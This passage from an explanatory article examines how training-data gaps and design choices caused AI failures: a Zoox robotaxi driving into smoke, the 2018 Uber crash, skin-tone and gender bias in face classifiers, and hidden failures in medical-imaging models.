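Zoox, a driverless taxi company owned by Amazon, had a failure that looks more like a missing condition. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty taxis drove into a fire scene in Las Vegas. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and there were no traffic cones around it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote worker guided it back out. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles and released new software on 15 July.

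Zoox wrote in its report to NHTSA that the update improved an existing ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke, but it told Bloomberg that it was "adding the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations" (quoted in Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*). The second description suggests that the old software had no way to handle at least some kinds of smoke.

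Missing training examples are only one possible explanation. Engineers may never have given the software a category for smoke, so it could not have reported smoke no matter how many smoky scenes were in the training data. Smoke can also hide objects from cameras and scatter the light from laser sensors. Zoox found no other event of this kind, and a single event can't show whether errors cluster.

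### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reconstructed what the software did and in 2019 published the fullest public account of such a failure.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software first labelled her a "vehicle", then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never labelled her a "pedestrian". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

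The software detected a likely collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

A combination missing from the training data could explain the changing labels. A person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and Uber may have had few or no examples of this at night. But the investigators traced the danger to the system's design, which did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Discarding an object's history and delaying the brakes could also have caused a crash with an object the classifier identified reliably. The investigators gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road, which they attributed to her looking at her phone.

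### Faces

Tests of face software can compare many more people than a crash investigation can. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and grouped them by sex and skin tone. A follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini (2019), *Actionable Auditing*, tested newer versions of the same programs. The table shows error rates:

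| Company | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Face++ shows why it matters to check combinations of skin tone and gender. It was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

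The makeup of two public face datasets suggests a reason. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one, IJB-A, and 86.2% of the other, Adience. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of IJB-A. These groups were scarce but not absent, so reweighting could help. The companies had not published their training data, so we know little about how closely it resembled these datasets.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, changed the skin tone in photographs while leaving the faces otherwise the same, and found that this had little effect on how the programs classified gender. They found evidence that the programs relied on the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and treated make-up as a sign that someone was a woman. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the data could still be the underlying cause of the errors, since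 it would leave a classifier with few examples of how those features vary. But darkening existing photographs would probably not fix the problem.

The rapid improvement shows that the errors were avoidable. It doesn't prove that new data caused the improvement, because Microsoft, for one, expanded its data and changed its classifier at the same time.

Official tests mostly cover a different task, deciding whether two pictures show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 programs and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. Many programs made more false matches for East Asian faces than for white ones, but some developed in China did not. This fits the idea that training data matters, although NIST didn't have the data to test it. NIST still publishes results by group, and the differences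 vary greatly between programs.

Error rates still differed widely between groups in at least one system in use in 2025. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police used to search a national database of faces. It measured how often a search for someone not in the database returned a match. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the average for Black people understated the rate for Black women. The UK Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

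### Medical images

Medical datasets can hide a group inside a broad label. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the middle or at the edges of the lungs. If nobody labels these types separately, a model's good average performance can conceal poor performance on one of them. Since serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, the type a model handles poorly may be the most dangerous.

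The researchers first measured the effect on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five. They trained a network to name only the group, then checked its accuracy on each class. The worst class in a group could be more than 30 percentage points below the group's average. To check whether these differences were due to chance, they shuffled the class labels within each group, which reduced the variance in accuracy between classes by an average of 66%. Most of the variation therefore reflected real differences between the classes.

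They then damaged the training data for one class at a time. In one version they removed 75% of its pictures, and in another they gave 25% of its pictures random group labels:

| Pictures tested | Original data | Most pictures of the class removed | Some labels of the class wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 78% | 64% | 73% |
| All marine mammals | 69% | 65% | 67% |
| Mountains | 90% | 71% | 73% |
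| The group that includes mountains | 87% | 82% | 82% |

Accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points, but a developer who measured only the accuracy across all marine mammals would have seen a fall of 4. For mountains, wrong labels reduced accuracy almost as much as missing pictures did, so a developer can't tell from the drop alone which problem the data has. The 5-point fall for dolphins with wrong labels could be due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures per class.

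Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found similar differences in a program that detects hip fractures in X-rays. It detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which are the ones a doctor is most likely to need help with.

A chest X-ray model for detecting collapsed lungs had probably learned to look for chest drains, the tubes doctors often insert to treat the condition. Its AUROC was 0.94 for patients who already had a drain and 0.77 for those who didn't. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data had a drain, so the overall AUROC of 0.87 mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. Relying on the drain is a shortcut rather than a data gap, since the data included untreated patients.

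Children come closer to being a true missing subgroup for software developed on adult X-rays. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence Approved for Adults for the Interpretation of Pediatric Chest Radiographs* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) tested such software on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 18 or under. The software agreed with a children's radiologist in 87.5% of cases. Agreement rose to 96.9% when the researchers left out children aged two or younger and ignored the software's findings of an enlarged heart.

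A healthy baby's heart fills more of the chest than an adult's, so software that has learned adult proportions may call it enlarged. This is a plausible reason why the errors were concentrated among the youngest patients and tended to be false reports of an enlarged heart. Older children were also outside the software's intended group, but their chests look more like those of adults. This matches the laboratory finding that the harm from a gap depends partly on how closely the missing inputs resemble those in training. However, the researchers made both exclusions at once, so the rise to 96.9% doesn't show how much of the problem was due to age alone.

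### From an incident to its cause

Laboratory experiments usually end with the classifier's output. The road cases also show how a system acts on that output. It can detect a hazard correctly and still respond badly, or lose useful information because a label keeps changing. The cases also show that a repair is hard to confirm when the failure is rare and the next road closure looks different from the last.

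But these cases can't show how often data gaps cause such failures. In NHTSA's reports on the flood, June construction and smoke recalls, the field for the cause of the defect is blank. The cases are also a biased sample, because errors that nobody notices don't lead to recalls.

Companies could determine the cause in many of these cases. Waymo could replay the sensor recordings from a closed-lane incident and find the first component that went wrong. If the car failed to recognise the cones, engineers could add similar scenes to the training data and retrain, using the same controlled comparison as in the white dog example.
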